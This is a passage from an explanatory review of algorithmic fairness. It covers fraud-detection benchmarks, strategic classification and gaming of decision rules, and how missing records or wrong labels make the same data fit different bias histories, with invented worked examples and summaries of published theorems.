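The suite is a limited test of evasion. The change in Variant V happens all at once and would be the same whatever model a researcher used, whereas real fraudsters respond to the model they face. A method that does well on Variant V is robust to one shift but might fail against fraudsters who keep adapting. The synthetic records are also less informative than the real ones. At the same FPR, the best models caught about 75% of the fraud in the original data but about 55% in the synthetic data. Jesus and colleagues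 warn against using models trained on the suite to detect real fraud.

### How later studies use the suite

Many studies use only the base dataset, so they learn little about evasion. Examples include Yalcin and colleagues' work on rare groups and rare fraud, and *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (Dong and Quan, 2026), which develops a neural network meant to treat people alike if they differ only in a sensitive feature. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024), which studies how people choose among competing services, used Variant V, but chose it because its fraud was the easiest to separate. It then removed the records that a standard classifier got wrong, making the dataset easier than the one Jesus and colleagues designed.

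*Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nasif, Jahin and Mridha, 2025) uses all six datasets and compares groups by age, income and employment. Its network, which imitates the electrical pulses of brain cells, caught 90.8% of fraud at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, with FPR ratios above 98%. In the earlier studies of such data that it cites, detection rates ranged from 25% to 75% in one, depending on the dataset, and from 47% to 57% in the others. The 90.8% even exceeds the 75% that Jesus and colleagues achieved on the more informative original data, so other researchers should try to reproduce it before relying on it.

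*Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) is closer to the suite's purpose. It adds rules from a large language model to fraud detectors without retraining them, and treats the five variants as shifts the combined system should withstand. It also tests the method on transactions from an e-commerce platform that approves a small sample of purchases regardless of their fraud score. Such a sample reveals changes in fraud that a company would miss if it saw outcomes only for the transactions its model approved.

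### Evasion, honest adjustment and tampering

People can change their data to get a better decision without cheating. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books. The paper calls this gaming and describes it as "not dishonest or against the rules". A fraudster who hides signs of fraud is dishonest, but the statistical effect is the same, because in both cases the features change and the true label does not.

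Other adjustments change the outcome as well as the prediction. A borrower who pays off debts to raise a credit score may also become more likely to repay the next loan. A lender should welcome this, and *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) mentions research on models that encourage such effort.

Deliberate corruption of training data is a different problem from evasion because it happens before the model is trained. Someone who plants false records or labels makes the training data inaccurate, whereas evasion leaves the old records accurate but out of date. A bank can look for tampering by checking where its records came from, but evasion shows up only in new cases whose outcomes the bank learns.

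### When adjustment costs one group more

The theory of strategic classification treats a decision as a game with two moves. An institution publishes a rule, and then each person changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. Hardt and colleagues showed that if the institution knows these costs, it can often account for the changes by setting a stricter rule. For a broad class of costs, their algorithm comes as close as desired to the best accuracy possible in the game. They prefer this approach to secrecy, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions.

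Their solution assumes that adjusting is equally easy for everyone. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) asked what happens if it is easier for one group, as when richer families can pay for courses that prepare their children for an admissions test.

In this research the positive label is the desirable one, such as being qualified, so a wrongful rejection is a false negative. (In fraud detection it is a false positive.)

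Suppose that a college has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with natural test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Applicants with a natural score of at least 60 are qualified. Coaching raises scores without making anyone better qualified. Members of group A will pay for up to 20 extra points to get in, but each point costs members of group B twice as much, so they will pay for only 10. The college must use one threshold for everybody. (These numbers are invented.)

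| Threshold | Lowest natural score accepted (A / B) | Unqualified people accepted (A / B) | Qualified people rejected (A / B) | Average cost of acceptance for qualified people (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 / 50 | 200 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0% / 0% |
| 70 | 50 / 60 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6% / 13% |
| 75 | 55 / 65 | 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 14% / 28% |
| 80 | 60 / 70 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 25% / 50% |

The last column gives the cost of reaching the threshold as a share of what acceptance is worth, averaged over all qualified people, including those who would not pay it.

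A threshold of 60 makes no allowance for coaching and produces 300 errors. A threshold of 80 is exactly right for group A but rejects a quarter of the qualified people in group B, while 70 is exactly right for B but accepts 100 unqualified people from A. Hu and colleagues prove that every sensible threshold lies between these two, and that its errors always favour the group with lower costs: it accepts some unqualified people from that group and rejects some qualified people from the other. (At either end of the range, only one of these errors occurs.) Using 80 for A and 70 for B would remove every error, but treating the groups differently is often illegal.

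In the example, every threshold from 70 to 80 produces 100 errors in total because each extra point is as hard to gain as the last. Hu and colleagues show that if each extra point is harder to gain than the one before, the threshold with the fewest errors suits group A, so all the errors are wrongful rejections in group B. This result assumes evenly spread scores, groups of equal size and equal penalties for the two kinds of error.

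Subsidising coaching for group B can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the college uses a threshold of 70, because it considers wrongful rejections slightly worse than wrongful acceptances. It then subsidises coaching for group B, whose members can now afford enough to raise their scores by 15 points. The college can raise its threshold to 75 and still accept every qualified member of B, while halving the number of unqualified people it accepts from A. But the same members of B get in as before, and almost all of those who need coaching now spend more on it. Members of A with natural scores between 50 and 55 lose their places, and others in A pay for more coaching, so only the college gains. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, though not that subsidies usually have this effect.

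Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, focus on the cost in the last column, which they call the social burden. They prove that when an institution becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming, the burden on qualified people rises. If adjustment costs one group more, the gap between the groups' burdens also grows with the threshold, even when qualified people in both groups have the same features. In the example, raising the threshold from 70 to 80 increases the gap from about 6% to 25% of what acceptance is worth. The higher threshold does not reduce total errors, so the college should stay at 70 unless it is much more worried about accepting unqualified people than about rejecting qualified ones.

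The gap can grow even when raising a score is equally hard for everyone. Using 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A stricter cutoff therefore requires a larger share of reliable black borrowers than of reliable white borrowers to raise their scores. The scores were real, but the researchers had to assume how hard they were to raise, so the study shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

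They recommend that institutions choose a threshold between the one that ignores gaming and the one that fully guards against it. Later studies look for other compromises. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) proposes minimising the error of whichever group fares worst after people have responded. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) gives a numerical example in which a decision-maker discourages manipulation and greatly reduces unfairness with little loss to itself, but this result depends on the conditions chosen.

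### When a model trained to be fair becomes less fair

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, compare an ordinary model, trained only for accuracy, with a fair one, trained to narrow a gap between groups. They assume that gaming the model is equally hard for both groups, yet find that it can make the fair model less fair than the ordinary one.

Suppose that a programme selects everyone whose score reaches a threshold, and that without gaming it would select these shares of two groups (also invented):

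| Threshold | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group selected | 75% | 65% | 45% | 25% |
| Disadvantaged group selected | 60% | 45% | 30% | 17% |
| Gap in percentage points | 15 | 20 | 15 | 8 |

The ordinary model uses a threshold of 60 and has a gap of 15 points. The fair model uses 70, which reduces the gap to 8. If everyone can raise their score by up to 20 points, these thresholds select people with natural scores of at least 40 and 50, respectively. The ordinary model's gap is still 15 points, but the fair model's gap rises to 20.

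The fair model narrowed the gap by rejecting people just above the ordinary threshold, who were mostly from the advantaged group. These people are close enough to the new threshold to be accepted again by gaming the model.

For models that use one score, Estornell and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs for some amount of gaming if and only if the fair model is more selective than the ordinary one. The proof covers gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. It requires the gap to rise to a single peak and then fall as the threshold increases, as in the table. This was approximately true of most of the single features they examined. A fair model avoids the reversal if it accepts more people from the disadvantaged group instead of rejecting more from the advantaged one.

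The experiments simulated gaming on existing records of reoffending, law students' bar exams and crime in local communities. For models with many features, the reversal was common in the law school and community data but infrequent in the reoffending data, possibly in part because the predictive features in the reoffending data had weaker links to race. When the reversal occurred, the fair model also became more accurate than the ordinary one, because a stricter threshold is harder to game.

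In fraud detection, "more selective" means blocking more applications. A bank that equalises its groups by blocking more people in the group it had treated leniently should therefore test whether the improvement lasts once fraudsters adapt. However, the theory assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Estornell and colleagues also assume that nobody can lie about their group, but fraudsters in the bank data can.

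### Who pays for impersonation

The age in a fraudulent application is whatever the fraudster claims. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the fraud rate may be higher among older applicants because fraudsters pose as older people to get a larger credit line.

A few impostors are enough to produce such a gap. Suppose a bank has 2,000 honest older applicants, 8,000 honest younger ones and 110 fraudsters. If the fraudsters claim ages in the same proportions as the honest applicants, 22 pose as older people and the fraud rate is 1.1% in both groups. If 40 pose as older people instead, the fraud rate is 2% among older applicants and 0.9% among younger ones, close to the rates in the base dataset, even though the honest applicants are the same.

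A model trained on the second set of records will treat a high age as evidence of fraud, so it will wrongly flag some honest older people. If the fraudsters later start to pose as younger people, the model will keep blocking honest older applicants at the same rate until the bank changes it. Retraining may then shift the false positives to honest younger people.

The case for equalising prevalence in the training data is stronger here than it was for re-arrest, because the gap may reflect how fraudsters disguise themselves rather than how older people behave. But the bank would probably then catch fewer of the fraudsters who pose as older. Verifying applicants' ages would be better, if the bank can do it reliably, because it would expose the impostors without making honest older people look more suspicious.

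## Missing or mislabelled applicants: one observed rate, several causes

If fraudsters pose as older people, a bank's records look the same as if older people committed more fraud. Missing records and wrong labels create a similar ambiguity. An analyst who finds a gap between two groups usually has only the recorded data, and different causes can produce the same data.

Suppose that an employer keeps records of past job applicants, with an assessor's verdict on whether each was qualified. (The numbers are invented.)

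| Marked as qualified | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced applicants | 300 of 450 (67%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Inexperienced applicants | 100 of 550 (18%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| All applicants | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |

Even if group A's records are complete and correct, at least three histories fit group B's.

- The gap is real. Of 800 applicants, 200 were qualified, or 25%.
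- Records are missing. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 were qualified, or 40%, as in group A. Half of those 400 are missing from the data, perhaps because they took other jobs and withdrew. That leaves 200 qualified people among 800.
- Labels are wrong. Of 800 applicants, 320 were qualified, again 40%. Assessors marked 37.5% of them, or 120 people, as unqualified. That leaves 200 marked as qualified among 800.

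### The same applicant in each history

Favier and colleagues derive a correction for each kind of bias. They assume that a person's chance of being missing from the data, or of having the wrong label, depends only on the person's group and true label.

For missing records, take people from one group who have the same features, and let t be the share who are truly qualified. If the data retain a share k₁ of the qualified people and k₀ of the unqualified ones, the recorded ratio of qualified to unqualified is k₁t to k₀(1 − t). Missing records therefore multiply the odds by a constant:

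recorded odds = (k₁/k₀) × true odds.

In the second history, k₁ is one half and k₀ is 1, so the true odds are twice the recorded odds. An experienced member of group B has a recorded probability of 0.50, or odds of 1 to 1. The true odds are therefore 2 to 1, and the true probability is 0.67.

Wrong labels change the probability itself, along the straight line described in the section on health costs. When the only errors are qualified people marked as unqualified, at a rate ε⁺, the line is simply

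recorded probability = (1 − ε⁺) × true probability.

With ε⁺ at 37.5%, a recorded probability of 0.50 means a true probability of 0.50/0.625, or 0.80. Counting people gives the same answers:

| History | Experienced and truly qualified | Inexperienced and truly qualified |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is real | 150 of 300 (0.50) | 50 of 500 (0.10) |
| Records are missing | 300 of 450 (0.67) | 100 of 550 (0.18) |
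| Labels are wrong | 240 of 300 (0.80) | 80 of 500 (0.16) |

An employer who interviews anyone with at least a 60% chance of being qualified should reject group B's experienced applicants in the first history and interview them in the other two. If the cutoff is 75%, the employer should interview them only in the third. None of the corrections changes the order of applicants within group B, so each is equivalent to choosing a different threshold for that group. The employer cannot tell from the records alone which threshold is right.

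The two biases can also occur together. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, combine them in one formula. If c = k₀/k₁ and t is again the true probability,

recorded probability = (1 − ε⁺)t / [(1 − c)t + c].

For example, a quarter of the qualified applicants might be missing, and assessors might have marked a quarter of the remaining qualified applicants as unqualified. A true rate of 40% would again appear as 25%, and a recorded probability of 0.50 would correspond to a true probability of 0.73. Many other combinations of missing and mislabelled applicants give the same 25%.

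The faulty records may also be group A's. Perhaps 1,600 people from group A applied, 400 of them were qualified, and half of the 1,200 unqualified applicants are missing from the data. Both groups then have a true rate of 25%, and every record in group B is correct. Favier and colleagues suspect something similar in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The administration relied heavily on tips from citizens for its data. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals for the same conduct, much of the fraud by Dutch nationals would be missing from the data.

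### Two assumptions about a fair world

To choose between histories, Favier and colleagues imagine a "fair world", the data as they would be without the bias, and consider two alternative assumptions about it.

- Statistical parity: the groups have equal rates of positive labels.
- "We're All Equal": people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. The groups' overall rates may still differ if, say, one has more experienced people.

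Statistical parity excludes the first history by assumption. (Whether a real gap should itself count as a bias is a separate dispute, covered in the section on re-arrest.) Each combination of an assumption and a kind of bias puts a condition on the recorded data:

| Assumption | Missing records | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates across groups | No condition: some pattern of missing records always fits | The ranges of true rates that each group's records allow must overlap |
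| Equal rates for people with the same features | The odds in one group must be a constant multiple of the odds in the other | The probabilities in one group must be a straight-line function of those in the other |

The condition on ranges follows from the limits that random label errors put on recorded rates. If assessors overlook 37.5% of qualified people regardless of their features, no kind of applicant can have a recorded rate above 62.5%. So if assessors had marked as qualified 90% of the group B applicants who held a particular certificate, they could have overlooked at most 10% of the group's qualified people. The group's true rate could then be at most 25%/0.9, or about 28%, which would exclude the third history. A similar argument about unqualified people gives a lower limit on the true rate.

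In the hiring data, these limits allow a true rate of 27% to 60% in group A and 17% to 50% in group B, so the two groups could have equal rates anywhere from 27% to 50%. At 50%, assessors would have overlooked a fifth of group A's qualified applicants and half of group B's, and every experienced member of group B would be qualified. Even an analyst who is sure that the true rates are equal and that mislabelling caused the observed gap cannot determine how large the errors are.

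Under "We're All Equal", the missing-records history fits the records, since group B's odds are half of group A's among both experienced and inexperienced applicants. The wrong-labels history doesn't fit if only group B has wrong labels. Group B's recorded rate should then be 62.5% of group A's for both kinds of applicant, but it is 75% among the experienced and 55% among the inexperienced. Wrong labels can fit if group A has some too, because a straight line then relates the two groups' recorded rates, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Assessors might have marked about 6% of group A's unqualified applicants as qualified and 22.5% of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified. Testing this would take at least a third kind of applicant.

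### One toy dataset, opposite diagnoses

Favier and colleagues illustrate the conditions with small invented datasets. One has 100 job candidates:

| Positive labels | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Total | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

At every level, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Under "We're All Equal", someone changing a third of the women's positive labels to negative would produce this gap. Missing records cannot explain it under the same assumption. If every candidate with a doctorate deserves a positive label, removing some of the women cannot make a third of the remaining women negative.

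If we assume statistical parity instead, the explanation for the same 100 records changes from wrong labels to missing women. Some men are certain to have a positive label and others are certain not to, so random errors cannot have affected the men's labels, and their true rate must be 71%. Label errors alone could only put the women's true rate between 27% and 41%, so they cannot explain the gap. Missing records can explain it if about 85% of the women with positive labels are absent from the data.

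The tests also require the exact probability for every combination of features, which no real sample provides. Favier and colleagues accept that the conditions are too strict to apply without relaxing them. Their more practical suggestion is that a model being much less certain about one group may be a sign of wrong labels, because label errors make outcomes harder to predict. This is a weak sign, because a model will also be less certain about a group if the features reveal less about it.

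### Why a correct model can fail demographic parity

An analyst who believes the true rates are equal might train a model to satisfy demographic parity. If records are missing, this can push the model away from the truth.

In the second history, a correct model gives experienced applicants a probability of 0.67 and inexperienced applicants 0.18. These probabilities average 40% over all 1,000 people who applied from group B, the same as in group A, but only 36% over the 800 in the records. The average is lower in the records because qualified people are more often experienced, so a third of the experienced applicants went missing but only one in eleven of the inexperienced. The model therefore seems to favour group A, even though its probabilities are correct for everyone.

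The same happens with decisions. If the employer accepts everyone with experience, it selects 45% of group A but 37.5% of group B's records. To equalise these shares without changing its decisions about group A, it would have to accept 60 inexperienced members of group B, each with an 18% chance of being qualified.

Favier and colleagues prove that such a gap remains whenever positives were more likely than negatives to go missing from one group and nobody went missing from the other, unless the features are unrelated to the outcome. Wrong labels do not cause this problem, because they leave the mix of features unchanged. So if the true rates are equal, a correct model's average scores are also equal in the records.

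This explains a result from simulations by Wick and colleagues. Penalising violations of demographic parity worked when labels were wrong but overcorrected when records were missing. One version avoided this by measuring the violation on a separate, representative sample, which did not need labels. An employer could do the same with a complete list of applicants and their features.

Favier and colleagues' own experiments only partly match the theory. As expected, adversarial debiasing, which discourages a model from revealing the group through its predictions, did best against wrong labels and did poorly against missing records. Reweighting the training data should in theory suit missing records, but it performed poorly even against those. Favier and colleagues suspect the random forest they used was the cause, but they have no firm explanation.

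### Blum and Stangl's theorem

Blum and Stangl ask when a fairness criterion can undo a bias without anyone measuring it. An employer would train a classifier to make as few errors as possible on the biased records, subject to the criterion. The aim is to recover the best classifier, meaning the one with the fewest errors on the true data. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The best classifier accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about the same share, η, of each. The errors fall evenly on all kinds of people. Together, these conditions make the groups' true prevalences equal.
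- Only group B's data are biased. Its positives stay in the data with probability β₁ and its negatives with probability β₀. A remaining positive then gets a negative label with probability ν. None of this depends on a person's other features.
- The classifier can treat the groups differently, and there is unlimited data.

If group B makes up a share r of the population, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier when both of these hold:

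(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality means that rejecting everyone in both groups would produce more errors on the biased records than the best classifier does. The second means the same for accepting everyone. Both hold for any amount of bias if group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third. Sharma and Deshpande later proved that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

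A criterion can fail in two ways. It may exclude the best classifier, because that classifier violates the criterion on the biased records. Or it may allow the best classifier but also a worse one that seems more accurate on those records.

The first kind of failure is easiest to see when the features show exactly who is qualified, so that the best classifier accepts all the qualified people and nobody else. On the hiring records, it would have these rates:

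| | Accepted among those marked qualified | Accepted among those marked unqualified | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400/400 = 100% | 0/600 = 0% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| Group B, records missing | 200/200 = 100% | 0/600 = 0% | 200/800 = 25% |
| Group B, labels wrong | 200/200 = 100% | 120/600 = 20% | 320/800 = 40% |

Equal opportunity compares the groups' values in the first column. These match under both biases because the people still marked as qualified are a random sample of all qualified people.

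Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so it compares the first two columns. The best classifier meets this requirement when records are missing but not when labels are wrong, because the 120 mislabelled people it accepts then count as false positives.

Equal opportunity also prevents the second kind of failure. In the hiring data, half of group B's experienced applicants are marked as unqualified. With slightly more bias, a classifier trained only for accuracy would reject everyone in group B. Under equal opportunity, it could do so only if it also rejected everyone in group A, which would add too many errors if group A is large and its labels are informative.

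### Demographic parity and wrong labels

Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity fails under both biases. The table supports this for missing records, where the best classifier accepts 40% of one group and 25% of the other. Their conclusion is too strong for wrong labels, where the best classifier accepts 40% of both groups and so satisfies demographic parity.

Sharma and Deshpande give exact conditions for demographic parity to recover the best classifier. If no records are missing, the main condition simplifies to

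1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η).

Blum and Stangl's first inequality simplifies to the same condition, and the other condition on each criterion always holds. In this model, demographic parity therefore corrects wrong labels exactly when equal opportunity does, which fits Favier and colleagues' analysis. Sharma and Deshpande's formula also covers missing records, but its derivation assumes the mix of features stays the same. Missing positives change that mix, so Blum and Stangl's negative result still applies when positives are missing.

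### When reweighting fails

Reweighting gives group B's recorded positives extra weight until they make up the same share as in group A. In the hiring data, each would count twice, so 200 positives and 600 negatives would become 400 and 600.

If records are missing, reweighting restores the original proportions. If labels are wrong, it raises the estimate for experienced applicants from 0.50 to 0.67, which is still below the true 0.80, but the classifier still makes the right decisions at a threshold of 50%. Blum and Stangl prove that, under their assumptions, reweighting recovers the best classifier when only one of these biases is present.

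It can fail when both occur. In their counterexample, the true prevalence is one quarter in each group, and the features show exactly who is qualified. Suppose 800 people apply from group B and 200 of them are qualified.

- Two-thirds of the 600 unqualified applicants are missing from the data, leaving 200.
- Assessors mark half of the 200 qualified applicants as unqualified.
- The data now contain 400 people, and 100 of them, or a quarter, are marked as qualified.

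Group B's recorded rate matches group A's, so reweighting changes nothing, but half of group B's qualified applicants have the wrong label. The best classifier accepts these mislabelled applicants, which counts as 100 errors against the recorded labels. Rejecting all of group B also gives 100 apparent errors, so the two classifiers tie in training. With slightly more mislabelling, training would produce the classifier that rejects all of group B. An equal opportunity constraint still recovers the best classifier here.

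### How far the theorem applies

The theorem's most important assumption is that true prevalence is equal across groups. Blum and Stangl defend it for some settings, such as crimes that two groups commit at about the same rate but for which police arrest one group much more often. In general, however, the assumption rules out the first history, in which true prevalence differs between the groups.

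A classifier trained under equal opportunity makes the same decisions from the same records, whatever produced them. If 60% of group B's qualified applicants were missing, instead of half, only 44% of its experienced applicants would appear qualified. The classifier would still accept the experienced applicants, which is right if records are missing, because the true figure is 67%. But if 44% were the true rate, the employer would be accepting people who were more likely to be unqualified than qualified. That may be justifiable on other grounds, but it would not make the classifier more accurate.

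The amount of data matters too. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* describes simulations of the theorem for missing positives, using equalised odds and a logistic regression with only seven parameters. The constrained model agreed with the best classifier on an average of 84% of test cases with 300 training records, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. At 3,000 records, an unconstrained model still did better if 20% or fewer of the minority's positives were missing. The simulation set η at 40%, so even the best classifier was wrong about two people in five. Less data might be enough where outcomes are easier to predict.

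The best classifier may make errors more often for some kinds of people than for others. Sharma and Deshpande extend the theorem to error rates that vary with the features up to some limit, provided the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the true data. They also extend it to other kinds of data by letting the classifier decline to decide uncertain cases.

The assumption that the bias depends only on the group and the true label is harder to relax. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, describe a CV-screening model that unfairly favours men. One man writes about himself in the third person, so the word "he" reveals his sex, and another writes "I". The model may rank the first man higher even if the second is just as good. No change of threshold can correct this, as with health costs that depend on where a patient lives.

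Favier and Calders prove that several common assumptions in fairness research imply that such cases never occur. One, which they call "No Harm, No Foul", is that any change that improves the fit to the recorded labels within a single group also improves the fit to the fair labels. Researchers rely on it whenever they choose the most accurate of several equally fair models. Many elaborate methods are unnecessary if the assumption is right, because separate thresholds are enough, and cannot correct the bias if it is wrong. Favier and Calders consider assumptions unavoidable but want researchers to state them.

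### Evidence from outside the records

The employer could distinguish the three histories by collecting a little more information. A log of everyone who applied would contain 1,000 names from group B if records were missing and 800 otherwise. A second, careful assessment of people marked as unqualified would reveal wrong labels. In the third history, 20% of these people are actually qualified, including 60% of the experienced ones, so reassessing 50 experienced applicants would probably be enough to detect the errors. If neither check found a problem, the gap would probably be real.

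These checks have limits. A log cannot include people who were discouraged from applying, and a second assessor may share the first one's prejudice. Ceccon and colleagues recommend seeking several alternative labels for the same outcome, and call for more research on detecting label bias. (The next section covers scores for detecting biases.)

### Writing the assumption into the model

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets users state how they think the bias arose by writing a short program whose rules have probabilities. For the third history, an employer would write a rule in which assessors mark a qualified member of group B as unqualified with probability 0.375.

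During training, a neural network estimates each person's true label. The program converts this estimate into a probability for the recorded label, and the network is adjusted until these probabilities fit the records. After training, the employer drops the program and uses the network's estimates of the true labels. In effect, this applies the straight-line correction during training, but a user can add rules for several biases at once. The templates cover wrong labels and distorted features, but not missing records.

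The program needs the error rates, which can come from knowledge of the setting or from a small sample with both true and recorded labels. Adriaensen and colleagues warn against learning the rates and the classifier together from biased records, because many combinations of rates and classifier fit the records equally well, and some of those classifiers are biased.

In simulations, the method came close to a network trained on true labels when it was given the correct rates. When the groups really differed, it preserved the difference, while the other corrections tested wrongly removed it.

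A test with real people used records of 856 students whose exam results were known. In an earlier study, annotators had guessed who would pass, after priming that biased them against male students. When trained on these guesses, the method predicted the actual results better than the other corrections did, although the others seemed better when judged against the guesses themselves. Simpler programs, such as one that assumed no errors in students' favour, did better than the full one. Only 149 students had failed, so the estimated rate of errors in students' favour may have been unreliable.

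Small mistakes in the assumed rate did little harm. In a simulation with a true rate of 30%, accuracy was highest when the program assumed 30% and changed little at nearby values. But this test varied only the size of the assumed bias, not its kind. If records were missing but the employer wrote the rule for wrong labels, the program would rate group B's experienced applicants at about 80% when the true figure was 67%.

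## Other classifications in research, standards and European law

An employer who writes a rule for how a bias arose must choose from a list of possible biases. The conditions covered so far describe patterns in the data, such as unequal numbers or wrong labels. Other researchers classify biases by their cause or by the stage at which they enter a project. European law uses broader terms, such as "representative" and "free of errors".

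### Stages, processes and causes

Suresh and Guttag divide a machine learning project into stages and list six sources of harm:

- Historical bias is already in the world before anyone collects data. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so accurate image results for "CEO" would show few women.
- Representation bias arises when the sample has too few examples of some people.
- Measurement bias arises when features or labels are poor stand-ins for what the developer wants to know.
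- Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups for whom the same features mean different things. For example, levels of HbA1c, a blood marker for diabetes, differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex.
- Evaluation bias arises when the test data or the chosen measure hides a failure.
- Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something else, as when judges use a score for the risk of reoffending to decide the length of a sentence.

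This scheme helps to choose a remedy. Collecting more records changes who is in the sample but not how they are measured, which is why it improved the smile detector and not the model that rated job candidates. However, the paper's claim that purely random measurement error does no lasting harm if there is enough data is too optimistic. In the flip model from the section on health costs, random label errors distort the recorded probabilities however many records there are.

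Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, arrange biases in a loop in which data shape algorithms, algorithms influence users, and users produce new data. Joachim Baumann and colleagues, in a paper reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, build on this loop and identify four processes that generate biased data. Historical bias affects the world the data describe, while measurement bias, representation bias and omitted variable bias affect only how the data record it. In omitted variable bias, the data lack a relevant variable, so a model relies more on features that depend on the group.

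To compare these processes, they simulated college admissions. In simplified form, their equations for a skill R and a recorded test score S are

R = (random variation) − h · Z and S = R − m · Z + noise,

where Z is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the other. Historical bias, h, lowers the group's actual skill, perhaps because its schools are worse. Measurement bias, m, lowers only the score. Either could produce the same 50-point gap in test scores.

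Hiding applicants' group from the model made no difference under historical bias, because the groups differed in the skill itself. Under measurement bias, hiding the group reduced accuracy and created unfairness, because a model given the group can add back the missing 50 points. An admissions office would therefore need to know why the scores differ before deciding whether to hide the group.

Adriaensen and colleagues point out that historical and measurement bias on the label are mathematically equivalent in this simulation. The two biases differ only in interpretation, which depends on which labels the researcher decides to call true.

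Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, classify biases in medical images by cause. The patient's group may affect how common a disease is (a prevalence disparity), how it looks (a presentation disparity) or how people label it (an annotation disparity). Each can be legitimate or not:

| Disparity | A difference the model should use | A difference it should not use |
|---|---|---|
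| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common at older ages | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts the recorded rates of disease by race |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue differs in density | Clinics in different places send patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease |
| Annotation | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software labels scans from written reports, and does so less accurately in some languages |

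The two examples in each row can produce the same data, which is a medical case of the problem that several histories can fit one dataset. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining that the model will be used in an unbiased setting and asking whether the difference would remain there. If it would, ordinary training is appropriate, and the model may even need to know the patient's group. If not, the remedy depends on the cause. Rebalancing the data can correct a prevalence disparity, while bad annotation may require new labels. An illegitimate presentation disparity may have no general solution except better data.

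Their definition of an unbiased dataset also avoids a problem with the formula for class-conditional differences. They divide an image into signs of disease and signs of the patient's group, and call the dataset unbiased if the signs of the group don't help predict the label once the signs of disease are known. By this definition, landline numbers that reveal an applicant's age but are unrelated to fraud are harmless. But nobody observes this division directly.

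Charles Jones and Ben Glocker use the same definition in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* to prove a limit on methods that remove group information. If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a method that discards group information an ordinary model would have used must also discard something useful for prediction. Such a method can therefore improve predictions only if the link between group and outcome differs between training and use.

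### One collection of chest X-rays

ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, contains 112,120 images taken of 30,805 patients between 1992 and 2015. Software assigned labels for 14 diseases based on the radiologists' reports. Ceccon and colleagues used one image per patient. In their version, 46% of the patients are women, and the labels are positive for about 41% of men and 40% of women.

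The table classifies what could be wrong with this collection. Some rows describe possibilities, not known faults.

| Possible problem | Stage (Suresh and Guttag) | Process (Baumann) | Cause (Jones and colleagues) | Statistical condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model will serve a population with a larger share of women | Representation | Representation | None | Under-representation |
| Men have slightly more recorded disease | Historical, if the cause is unjust | Historical, if the cause is unjust | Prevalence | Prevalence disparity |
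| A disease looks different in women | Aggregation | None | Presentation | Class-conditional difference |
| The software misreads more of one group's reports | Measurement | Measurement | Annotation | Label bias |
| Only people whom a doctor sent for an X-ray appear | Representation | Representation | Any of the three | Selective labels |
| Patients or equipment have changed since 2015 | Representation | Representation | None, if all groups change alike | Train-test difference |

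"Representation bias" covers three rows of the table that need different remedies. Adding images of women would help with the first row, but not with patients who never had an X-ray. Aggregation bias is also a broad category, because it can arise when groups differ only in how common the outcome is. In the bank example, the same features meant a 14% chance of fraud in one group and 4% in the other, only because fraud was more common in the first group. A single model that didn't account for this difference would have aggregation bias, even though fraudsters looked the same in both groups.

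The causal scheme is the most precise about remedies, but it omits group size. A collection with only ten women could count as unbiased under its definition, and Jones and colleagues would attribute the resulting errors to training, not the data. Their position is consistent, but a hospital with ten images of women would still need more.

None of the three schemes has a separate category for people who change their behaviour to evade a model. The statistical conditions, in turn, do not cover deployment bias or whether a difference is just.

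### Data without labels

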